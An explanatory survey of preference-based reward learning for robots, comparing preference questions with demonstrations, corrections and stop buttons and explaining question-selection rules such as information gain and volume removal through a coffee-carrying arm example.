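# Robots that ask before they act: preference questions compared with demonstrations, live feedback and a stop button

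## What a robot can be unsure of, and four ways a person can tell it

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics for finding out how a person wants a job done. The robot shows the person two or more ways of doing the job, asks which is better, and works out from the answers what the person cares about. Engineers could instead write the person's wishes into the robot as a formula, but such formulas are hard to get right, and different people want different things. A person can also teach a robot by performing the job for it, pushing its arm when it strays, or standing by to press a stop button. The robot can learn what the person wants in any of these four ways, but they require quite different things of the person.

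### The coffee, the laptop and the person

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby. The user may want the cup kept well away from both, from only the laptop, from only the person, or from neither (the laptop may be old, and the user may just want the coffee quickly). Before the user has given any sign, the robot gives each possibility a probability of 25%.

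*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses nearly the same scene. A simulated arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a human. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are in the scene but are irrelevant to the task. That robot must also learn how much the user cares about keeping the cup upright and the arm low over the table. The example here omits those two concerns so that the arithmetic fits in a small table of numbers.

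A trajectory is one complete course of robot motion, from start to finish. The arm here has four to pick from: straight across, a detour around the laptop, a detour around the person, or a detour around both. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that somebody may care about. This example has three features: whether the cup clears the laptop (1 or 0), whether it clears the person (1 or 0), and how many detours the arm makes. A reward function is a rule that scores trajectories by how well they match what the user wants, and its simplest form is a weighted sum of features:

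reward = (laptop weight × laptop cleared) + (person weight × person cleared) − (0.5 × detours)

The laptop weight is 1 for a user who cares about the laptop and 0 for one who does not, and the person weight works the same way. Each detour subtracts half a point because every user prefers faster coffee, all else equal. The robot knows this penalty from the start.

| The user wants the cup away from | Straight across | Around laptop | Around person | Around both |
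|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| the laptop only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| the person only | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Real systems use the same sum, but the weights can take any value, so the robot has to consider a continuous range of possible users instead of four. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preferences, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, cap the overall size of the weights. They represent the robot's uncertainty with a thousand sample sets of weights.

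The robot can only be unsure about the weights of features on its list, and no amount of teaching removes this limit. If the user also minds the noise of the motors and no feature measures noise, the robot will attribute the user's choices to something else.

### From a choice to a belief

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the reward functions the user might have. Each thing the user does is evidence, which the robot uses to update its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each row in the table by the chance that a user with that reward function would have done what this user just did, then rescales the four results so that they add up to 100%.

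To apply the rule, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their reward function. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Psychologists and economists use the same formula, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The paper derives it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person beyond requiring that their choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward. A larger distance means a lower β.

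In this example, β = 4 and the robot asks whether the user prefers the straight path or the detour around the laptop. A user who cares about the laptop scores the detour half a point higher and picks it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. A user who does not care about the laptop picks it 12% of the time. If the user picks the detour, "both" and "the laptop only" rise from 25% to 44% each, and the other two rows fall to 6% each. The chance that the user cares about the person stays at 50% because both trajectories pass the person at the same distance.

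Four equally likely possibilities amount to two bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that choosing between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit, because there are only two possible answers. It gives the full bit only if the robot thought both answers equally likely beforehand and the user never makes mistakes. With a user who answers correctly 88% of the time, the laptop question provides 0.47 bits on average. The coffee case therefore needs at least two questions, and more if the user makes mistakes. Showing all four trajectories at once and asking for the favourite would raise the maximum to two bits, but the user would have more to watch and compare.

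### Why anyone asks, if an answer carries so little

A demonstration, in which the person performs the task for the robot to learn from, gives far more information than a comparison. Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration reveals the person's action at every time step, while a comparison reveals a single choice. In the coffee example, the person demonstrating chooses among all four trajectories, so one flawless demonstration would provide both bits at once.

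The case for asking rests on how hard it is to give good demonstrations. Much of the robotics work on preference questions descends from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which starts from the observation that people struggle to steer an arm with many joints, or perform an aggressive driving manoeuvre, the way they would like the robot to do it. They also struggle to say how many points a motion deserves, but find it easier to say which of two motions is better.

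Comparisons were not new in 2017. Bıyık and colleagues list work on them from 2011 and 2012, and Jeon and colleagues credit an earlier paper with choosing the questions actively. What Sadigh and colleagues added was a system that composed its questions from scratch, out of continuous trajectories in scenes with other moving agents. In a driving task it homed in on the right reward faster than systems that did not choose their questions or did not compose them. (Their rule for choosing has since acquired rivals.)

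The coffee scene shows a less obvious problem with demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and who passes the laptop at varying distances because nobody can control everything at once. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the laptop was unimportant or the user was busy.

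The same thing can happen with the person at the table. Suppose the user cares about both the laptop and the person, but demonstrates a detour around only the laptop. A robot that assumes β = 4 for every feature becomes confident in the wrong answer, putting 78% on "the laptop only" and 12% on the user caring about the person at all. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own rationality coefficient. If the coefficient for the person is zero, the demonstration is equally likely whether or not the user cares about the person, so the robot's belief on that point stays at 50%. The person's distance is then an underspecified feature, one that matters to the user but that the teaching did not make clear. More demonstrations given with the same inattention would not help, but a question can direct the user's attention to that feature.

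### Before the robot acts, or while it moves

Jeon and colleagues treat all the usual ways of teaching a robot as a person's choices, each from a different set of options. This makes the four methods comparable. They also differ in when the person does the work.

| Method | When the person works | What the person chooses among |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | before the robot acts | every trajectory they could have performed |
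| Preference question | before the robot acts | the two or more trajectories on show |
| Correction or rating | while the robot moves | the pushes they could have given; for a rating, good or bad |
| Stop button | while the robot moves | pressing it or letting the robot carry on |

In the first row, the robot has to guess what options the person had. Jeon and colleagues consider this a risk because a wrong guess about what the person could have done leads to wrong conclusions about what they wanted. For example, if a user can't physically swing the arm around the laptop, the robot may wrongly conclude that they rejected that route. When the robot asks a question, the options are explicit.

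A correction is a change the person makes to the robot's motion while it is under way. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm carries a coffee mug down to a table while the user sits nearby. If the arm tilts the mug or holds it too high, the user pushes the arm. An ordinary compliant arm gives way but returns to its old path when the user lets go, so the user has to keep pushing. The robot in the paper treats the push as evidence about the reward function and changes the rest of its motion. This evidence is rough because somebody who pushes a many-jointed arm sideways usually moves it in other directions too, so the robot may learn things the user never meant. With ratings, the person marks the behaviour as good or bad instead of pushing the arm, and the robot treats the mark as a comparison between what it did and what the person expected.

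In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the stop button is a source of information about the user's preferences as well as a safety device. A press means that the user prefers the motion so far, followed by standing still, to the motion that was coming. Not pressing is also a choice, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that a robot may read silence as agreement, but it would be rash to infer much from it. If the user lets the arm go straight across, the robot learns only that the user preferred this to the arm stopping over the table with a full cup in its grip. The user may well have much preferred the detour. If the user was looking at their phone, their silence is not evidence of any preference.

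### What the person pays

Time is the easiest demand on the person to measure. Answering a question includes watching the trajectories, so comparing two ten-second motions one after the other takes at least twenty seconds. A demonstration takes as long as the person needs to perform the task, often more than once.

Counting questions leaves out the time a person spends waiting for them. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that composing a good question takes heavy computation, and that the person sits idle until it finishes. They therefore compose questions in batches, ten at a time in their experiments. This cuts the total time but takes more questions to learn the same thing, because the robot composes the whole batch before it gets an answer to any question in it.

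Demonstrations by hand and corrections take the most physical effort, while picking one of two videos takes almost none. Losey and colleagues account for this effort in their reward function by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the force the person applies, so the ideal robot is one that nobody needs to push.

It is harder to say which method takes more mental effort. A person giving a demonstration has to manage several features at once, but answering questions can be taxing too. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In theory the question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but no human can answer it.

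The methods also differ in how much sustained attention they require. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a person gives on request from feedback that they volunteer. Someone who answers on request can look away between questions, but someone who volunteers corrections or guards a stop button has to keep watching, because they aren't prompted when to act. This watching takes effort even though most of it leads to no action.

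The last drawback is exposure to bad robot behaviour. People use corrections and stop buttons when the robot is already doing something wrong or is about to, such as carrying coffee too close to a laptop. Questions can show the bad behaviour on a screen instead. In their study of questions, Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe. With a safety filter they could have used a real arm, but the filter would have hidden the unacceptable trajectories, and they cite evidence that reward models trained on such filtered data give too high a score to behaviour that people reject.

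### How researchers measure the effort

Most of the evidence on effort comes from one questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, and according to NASA's manual the work took three years and more than 40 laboratory, simulation and in-flight experiments. After a task, the person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The overall workload score is a weighted average of the six. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, quotes the developers as dividing the scales into the three demands, which the task imposes on the person, and three that concern how the person interacts with it.

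NASA calls the index the gold standard for subjective workload, and *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a data visualisation paper, describes it as the de facto method. However, it scores only 38% on the catalogue's checklist for how a scale should be built. For comparing ways of teaching a robot, its coverage matters more. The physical and mental demand scales directly match two of the burdens on the person, but an average over all six scales can hide a large change in one of them, which matters when questions are compared with demonstrations. The temporal scale measures how hurried the person feels, not the minutes spent answering or waiting. The index has no separate scale for vigilance or for having a robot move too close, for example while carrying hot coffee. To measure these burdens, a study has to record them separately, with a clock, a measure of where the person was looking, and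 a count of the times the robot came too close.

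## Choosing which question to ask

The answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, so the number of questions a user has to answer depends largely on which ones the robot asks. A bad question takes as long to answer as a good one and may teach the robot nothing. Volume removal became the usual rule for choosing questions after Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 system, but information gain has largely replaced it. Some newer rules select questions based on how the robot will behave after the answer, rather than how well it will know the weights.

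### One round of the loop

The robot first draws a sample of reward functions from its belief, so that more likely ones appear more often. In the coffee example, it can list all four instead. When the weights can take any value, it usually draws the sample with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which moves through the possible weights in random steps and visits the more likely ones more often.

To get candidate questions, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions and searched through all of them. For each pair and each sampled reward function, the choice model gives the probability of each answer, and a formula turns these probabilities into a score for the pair. The robot shows the user the pair with the highest score, uses the answer to update its belief with Bayes' rule, and starts again with a new sample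 of reward functions.

This loop picks the best single question each time, without planning for later ones. Nearly everyone in the field takes this shortcut, because the best plan would have to account for every possible answer to every later question, and that computation quickly becomes intractable (in general the problem is NP-hard).

### Two ways to score a pair

Volume removal needs only the average probability of each answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the sampled reward functions, then

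volume removal = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

The name "volume removal" comes from Bayes' rule. Just before the robot rescales its probabilities, they add up to less than 1, and volume removal is the expected shortfall. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely, which sounds like a sensible property for a question.

Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

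H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a 95–5 choice has 0.286. Bıyık and colleagues show that the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights equals a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = H(average probability of the answer) − average of H(probability of the answer for each reward function)

The term before the minus sign is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The term after it is the user's own uncertainty, or how close to a coin toss the choice would be for somebody who knows what they want. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the user finds obvious.

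Suppose that users in the coffee example answer a clear question correctly 95% of the time. (For two trajectories that differ by half a point, this means a rationality coefficient of about 5.9 instead of the 4 used before.) The robot still gives each of the four kinds of user a probability of 25%, and it considers three pairs:

| The two trajectories | Average probabilities | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
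|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| differ only in distance from the laptop | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| single out users who care about both laptop and person | 27.5% / 72.5% | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 | 0.399 |
| are nearly identical | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The pair in the middle row could be the straight path and a route around both obstacles, so slow that only a user who cares about both would accept it. Three in four users will refuse the slow route, so the robot can already guess the answer and can expect to learn less from this question than from the laptop question.

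Volume removal gives the same score to the laptop question and to the nearly identical pair, because in both cases half of the total probability disappears before rescaling. With the laptop question, most of what disappears belongs to users who would have given the other answer. With identical paths, every row of the table shrinks by half and rescaling puts it back at 25%, so the user's answer doesn't change the robot's estimate.

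Even among the four trajectories in the original table, volume removal does not distinguish good questions from mediocre ones. All six possible pairs score exactly 0.5. Four of these pairs test for the laptop alone or the person alone and provide 0.714 bits. The other two provide only 0.486 bits, because half of the users would have no preference. For example, someone who cares only about the laptop gives a score of 0 to the straight path and also to the detour around both the laptop and the person.

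The robot that uses information gain asks about the laptop. If the user picks the path that keeps away from it, "both" and "the laptop only" rise to 47.5% each and the other two fall to 2.5% each. Asking about the laptop again now has an expected gain of only 0.167 bits, compared with 0.714 for asking about the person, so the robot asks about the person next without needing a separate rule against repeating questions. If the user picks the path that keeps away from the person, "both" rises to 90.25%, "the laptop only" and "the person only" are at 4.75% each, and "neither" is at 0.25%.

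These figures are right only if the model of the user is right. A user who answers the laptop question correctly only 70% of the time supplies 0.119 bits, not 0.714, and a robot that assumes 95% will also trust the answer too much. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method.

### Whether easier questions teach more

*Asking Easy Questions* proves that a question with identical options is always an optimal solution under volume removal. According to the paper, volume removal still worked in earlier systems because the search for the highest score tends to get stuck on other, locally optimal questions, which are more informative. Information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score, and computing it is of the same order of difficulty.

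Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, Driver (a car on a road with another vehicle), Tosser (a robot that throws a capsule towards baskets) and a reaching task for the Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones, where 1 means a perfect match. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks and fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

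These simulations are limited evidence because the simulated users followed the same choice model that the robot used to pick its questions, which guaranteed that the model was correct. Information gain was only slightly better than random questions at avoiding wrong answers. Much of its advantage in ease seems to come from volume removal being unusually bad, since that rule favors close calls.

The experiments with people are more relevant to how hard the questions are to answer. Fifteen people took part in the Driver and Tosser experiments and 12 in the one with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, which were described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule each question came from. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose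 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced significantly more pairs that they could not tell apart on Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005), but not on the Fetch robot. At the end of the Driver and Tosser experiments, participants compared the best trajectory according to the weights learned with one rule against the best according to the weights learned with the other. They preferred the information-gain trajectory on both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison on the Fetch because computing the best trajectory would have taken too long.

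This is fairly good evidence that people find the questions easier, and some evidence that the robot ends up behaving better. But the groups were small, and the study did not use the NASA questionnaire or report how long people took to answer.

*Asking Easy Questions* claims that choosing questions one at a time by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence, but the later journal paper by Bıyık and colleagues says there is no such guarantee. The proof would need questions to have diminishing value even when the robot chooses each one based on earlier answers, and information gain lacks this property. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the amount of volume removed, which can be large even when the robot learns nothing, as the identical paths show.

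### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Suppose the laptop weight in the coffee example can take any value instead of just 0 or 1. A detour lowers a path's score by half a point, so every user with a laptop weight above 0.5 wants the detour. A robot that maximises information gain may ask questions to find out whether the weight is 0.6 or 1.4, although it would carry the coffee along the same path either way.

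In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task and compared each with one user's weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights produced nearly the same driving.

Their alternative is to look for the mistake that would cost the user most. They score paths by cost, which works like reward with the sign reversed. Suppose the robot settles on weights for which path P is best, but the user's true weights make path Q best. The regret is the cost of P divided by the cost of Q, both measured with the user's true weights. If the best path costs 10 and the robot's choice costs 15, the regret is 1.5. To choose a question, the robot considers pairs of possible weights, adds up the regret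 in both directions, and multiplies the sum by the probability of each set of weights:

score = P(weights A) × P(weights B) × (regret of A's path under B + regret of B's path under A)

The method then shows the user the best path for A and the best for B. Wilde and colleagues expect people to tell the two paths apart easily because their costs differ a lot. In simulations, with no real users, the method learned good behaviour more efficiently than a competing technique and produced easier questions. The learning algorithm assumed the same error rate for every question, but the simulated users made more mistakes when the two paths were similar, so the method coped with a somewhat inaccurate model of the user.

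In the coffee table example, suppose such a rule measures regret as the number of points the user would lose. The worst mistakes are then confusing "both" with "neither" and confusing "the laptop only" with "the person only", each of which would lose the user a full point. The robot might therefore start by asking the user to choose between the straight path and the detour around both. The answer provides only 0.486 bits of information, but the robot can then expect to score 0.249 points with its best trajectory, compared with 0.225 after the more informative laptop question.

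The regret rule loses its lead at the second question. Two questions chosen by information gain raise the expected score to 0.45 out of a possible 0.5, while the regret rule's second question leaves its score at 0.249. The argument for maximum regret applies to tasks where many weights lead to the same behaviour, which Wilde and colleagues' driving example suggests is common. Here, each kind of user wants a different trajectory, so the rule has no redundant questions to avoid. Its first question is also hard for a user who cares about only one of the two obstacles, because both options score the same for that user.

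Another obstacle is computation, because the robot has to find the best trajectory for every set of weights it considers. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a broader method that avoids this. The designer supplies a function f that measures how alike two reward functions are in whatever respect matters for the job. For each possible answer the robot computes

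average of [P(answer | A) × P(answer | B) × f(A, B)] ÷ average of P(answer)

where the average on top runs over pairs of sampled reward functions A and B. Adding up the results for all the answers gives the score of the question. The product of the two probabilities is large only when both reward functions explain the answer well. A high score therefore means that, whatever the user says, the reward functions left standing will agree with each other in the way the designer cares about. Once they all agree, further questions have no value, even if the exact weights remain unknown. Information gain turns out to be a special case of this formula.

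Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f, each of which compares two reward functions. The first checks whether they predict the same answers to a set of test questions, and the second checks whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The third uses EPIC, an established distance between reward functions that ignores differences which cannot change the best behaviour. The test questions and trajectories can come from the setting where the robot will work, even if the user answers questions about a different one. This is useful when asking in simulation is safer or cheaper.

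In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, a Sawyer, but the reward function was meant for another, a Jaco. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures of success. They also did well on an artificial problem with 15 features, and the two versions that applied to written comments beat information gain on those too. The largest improvement across the experiments was 85%. Unexpectedly, on the written comments, the version built to predict answers matched the ranking better than the version built for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the shortcut of looking one question ahead may be responsible. Simulated users gave all the answers, about 95% of them consistent with their reward functions, so nobody yet knows whether people find these questions easy.

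### When the options stop getting better

Choosing questions by information gain can hide the robot's progress from the user. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that the robot looks for options that are tied according to its current estimate, because a tie makes the user's answer hard to predict. When the estimate is a weighted sum of features, widely different options that tie tend to do neither well nor badly on what the user cares about. As the estimate approaches the truth, the robot therefore shows more and more mediocre behaviour, even though it may know almost exactly what the user wants.

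Dennler and colleagues combine information gain with CMA-ES, a search method that draws candidates from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards whatever the user ranks highly. Because CMA-ES alone tends to produce options that look alike, they draw many candidates, sort them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and present the centre of each cluster. The user then sees options that are distinct and increasingly good.

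In simulations where users ranked four trajectories at a time, the combined method produced better options on average than information gain or CMA-ES alone, at every number of features tested. But information gain recovered the user's weights more accurately with four or eight features, and the combined method was more accurate only with 16 or 32. For a short session with a few known features, information gain therefore offers slightly more accurate learning, while the combined method offers a more encouraging experience. Dennler and colleagues also had non-experts teach a real arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures, and report that these users preferred the combined method.

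### Ten questions at a time

A robot can take a long time to choose a good question. In an experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot composed each question by volume removal. Participants waited about 45 seconds per question, and several complained. With 15 questions, the wait adds up to more than 11 minutes.

Composing questions in batches, as Bıyık and Sadigh proposed in 2018, reduces the user's wait. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) found that composing questions one at a time took 36 seconds per question on Driver, 46 on Tosser, 69 on a simulated lunar lander and 146 on a simulated swimming robot. Batches of ten took an average of about three seconds per question, so the user waits about half a minute for each batch and can then answer all ten questions without a break.

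Part of this saving comes from how the two methods obtained trajectories, not from batching. The slow method composed them from scratch, while the batch method picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a robot asking one question at a time would still have to redraw its sample of reward functions after every answer.

The difficulty with asking questions in a batch is that they can overlap. Suppose the coffee robot wants to ask two questions at once and picks each by its information gain alone. It may ask the user to compare the straight path with the detour around the laptop, and the detour around the person with the detour around both. Each question yields 0.714 bits on its own, but together they yield only 0.880 bits because both are about the laptop. One question about the laptop and one about the person together yield 1.427 bits.

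A good batch therefore needs questions that are both informative and different from each other. Successive elimination is the simplest method that worked well in the experiments. The robot starts with the 200 most informative questions, finds the two most alike, discards the less informative of them, and repeats this until ten are left. A more elaborate method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. With simulated users who never made mistakes, this method learned fastest on four of the five tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth, the lunar lander.

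Asking questions in batches takes more answers to teach the robot the same amount, but over the first four minutes the robot learned more from batches than from random questions or questions composed one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, because the early answers change the robot's belief most.

### How many answers a robot needs

With a handful of known features, a robot usually needs tens of answers. The following figures, from two of the papers by Bıyık and colleagues, are for learning without a demonstration. Adding one can reduce the number of questions considerably.

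| Task | Features | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm, reaching | 3 | simulated users | 20 |
| Driver | 4 | simulated users | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | simulated users | 35 |
| Driver, in batches | 4 | 10 people | about 70 |
| Tosser, in batches | 4 | 10 people | about 100 |

The question counts for simulated users and for people are not directly comparable. With simulated users, the count stopped at a fixed level of accuracy, whereas with people, Bıyık and colleagues looked at the learned behaviour and judged when it had become sensible. The counts for people still give an idea of the burden: if each trajectory lasts ten seconds, 100 questions mean more than half an hour of watching.

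The number of questions needed grows with the number of weights. Dennler and colleagues gave simulated users 30 rounds of ranking four trajectories, which can carry more information per round than choosing between two. When information gain was used to select the questions, the match between the learned and true weights, averaged over the whole session, was 0.93 for four features, 0.85 for eight, 0.61 for 16 and 0.37 for 32. The time to compute one question rose from 0.4 to 6.3 seconds, while the combined method took about 0.005 seconds throughout.

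A neural network is much harder to teach this way because it has so many weights. Suppose the robot has to place each weight in one of 16 ranges, which takes four bits per weight. If each answer gives at most one bit, four weights need at least 16 answers and 32 weights need at least 128. A small neural network with 10,000 weights would need 40,000. The last figure is too high, since many settings of a network produce the same rewards, but it illustrates how the number of answers grows with the number of weights.

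Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a reward function written as a weighted sum of features can be learned from few answers but can express only simple preferences. They add that less structured reward functions can express more but need a very large amount of data, and that a neural network has so many parameters that choosing questions carefully becomes impractical or no longer helps.

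Their compromise is a Gaussian process, which estimates the reward of a new trajectory from the rewards of similar ones and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. They tested it on a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. A weighted sum would need something like a separate feature for the distance to each target, but the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot because it does not assume that the reward rises or falls steadily with either. The robot can still choose its questions by information gain, but the number of features must stay small.

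A neural network can also supply the features, so that the user's answers set only their weights. In one simulated task by Dennler and colleagues, users chose a voice for a robot. The speech model describes each voice with 512 numbers, which the researchers reduced to the four combinations that vary most between voices. Similarly, for driving, a neural network learned from random driving how to summarise a trajectory in a few numbers. This left only four weights to learn. With questions chosen by information gain, the average match between the learned and true weights was 0.85 for voices and 0.95 for driving.

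This keeps the number of questions small, but what the robot can learn depends on what the compression keeps. The four combinations capture what varies most in the data, which may not be what a person cares about. If the compression discards a slight hiss that a user dislikes, the robot cannot learn that dislike, however well it picks its questions.

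## Putting the question in a form a person can answer

Once the robot has picked the trajectories to show, it needs a way for the user to answer. In the coffee example, the user has so far had two buttons, one for each trajectory. Adding a third button, a slider or a text box can give the robot more information from the same trajectories. The user then has fewer trajectories to watch overall, but may have to think more about each answer.

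| Format | What the person does | What one answer tells the robot | Main cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | picks one of two trajectories | which is better (at most 1 bit) | watching both and guessing at close calls |
| Choice with "about equal" | picks one or declares a tie | also whether the difference is small (at most 1.58 bits) | watching both |
| Ranking of three | puts them in order | the preference within every pair (at most 2.58 bits) | a third trajectory to watch and remember |
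| Sliding scale | marks how much better one is | the strength of the preference | deciding what each position on the slider means |
| Feature question | also says which feature decided the choice | the reason (at most 2.81 extra bits with seven features) | a second answer for each pair |
| Comparison in words | watches one trajectory and says how to change it | which feature to change, and in which direction | finding the words, then speaking or typing them |

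The limits in the table depend only on the number of possible answers, and real answers usually carry less.

### Allowing a tie

A user who cares only about the laptop gives the same score to the straight path and to the detour around both obstacles. If the robot makes them choose, they pick at random, and the robot treats the pick as evidence. An "about equal" button avoids this. Bıyık models it with a formula based on a 1977 paper by K. S. Krishnan, which adds one number to the usual choice model: δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person notices. For trajectories A and B,

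P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (δ + reward of B − reward of A)))

P(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (δ + reward of A − reward of B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2βδ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The person picks A more than half the time only if A beats B by more than δ. If δ is zero, the person never answers "about equal", and the formula becomes the forced-choice model.

Suppose that δ is a quarter of a point in the coffee example and clear questions still get 95% correct answers under forced choice. A user who scores two paths the same answers "about equal" 63% of the time, and a user who prefers one by half a point gives that answer 17% of the time. The information from the question about the laptop alone rises slightly, from 0.714 to 0.735 bits. But the information from the choice between the straight path and the detour around both obstacles rises from 0.486 to 0.873 bits, which makes it the better first question.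 If the user answers "about equal", the robot can be 98% sure that they care about exactly one of the two obstacles and only has to find out which.

The label on the button matters too. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses nearly the same formula with δ set to 1, but labels the button "I don't know". People may press it because the options are equally good, they missed the difference, or they did not understand the question. The formula treats all three cases as a tie, which is right only in the first.

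Easy questions can also limit how precisely a robot learns a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that recovering preferences exactly requires observing decisions where the person is nearly indifferent, which are probably the hardest to make. To distinguish a laptop weight of 0.55 from one of 0.6, the coffee robot would have to ask about detours that are barely worth the delay. It usually doesn't need to, because any weight above 0.5 leads to the same path. The trade-off between ease and accuracy matters mainly when a small change in a weight would change what the robot does.

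### Order and strength

Dennler and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left, and so on. For three trajectories,

P(A, then B, then C) = P(A out of A, B and C) × P(B out of B and C)

In the coffee example, a user who cares only about the laptop would rank the detour around the laptop first, the straight path second and the detour around the person last. If they get each clear pair right 95% of the time, they give this exact order 90% of the time.

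In an experiment with real robots, Dennler and colleagues showed people only three motions at a time because working memory is limited. Each handover by the robot arm lasted nine seconds, so one ranking took at least 27 seconds of watching. People in a pilot study also needed to refer back to motions from earlier rounds, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box that kept one motion available for comparison.

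A ranking shows which options a user prefers but not how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave users a slider to show the strength of their preference. Users with laptop weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would both choose the detour, but the first would move the slider slightly and the second a long way. The difference matters if the table is too crowded for the arm to avoid both the laptop and the person.

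Two user studies suggested that the slider made learning more effective, although the researchers acknowledge that a plain choice between two trajectories takes the least effort.

### Asking for the reason

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan asked people to explain their choices. Participants watched two ways of driving in a simulator and picked one. They then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their preference. The robot assumes that a person is more likely to name a feature if it accounts for more of the difference in reward:

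P(feature) is proportional to exp(β × size of (weight × difference in that feature))

This β is separate from the one for the choice itself, since a person may be better at choosing than at explaining.

Ten students answered 20 questions with the follow-up about features and 20 without it. The researchers learned one reward function from each set of answers and had the students compare the resulting driving in ten test situations. The students chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it as closer to what they wanted and better at balancing safety and efficiency.

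Some of this improvement may have come from users choosing more accurately rather than from their explanations. In a pilot study, the rationality coefficient for choosing between trajectories was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. For options half a point apart, as in the coffee example, users would choose correctly 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. Most users felt that being asked for a reason helped them compare. But when the system planned to ask for a reason, it also favoured pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features. Such pairs may be easier to judge even without the question.

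Participants could skip the feature question. In simulations with noisy users, the robot assigned a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones after 40 questions if users could skip, compared with 0.6 if they had to answer everything. The probability dropped to 0.23 when the system tried to anticipate skips when choosing questions. The researchers suspect that volume removal, the rule that chose the questions, works badly with this more detailed model of the user.

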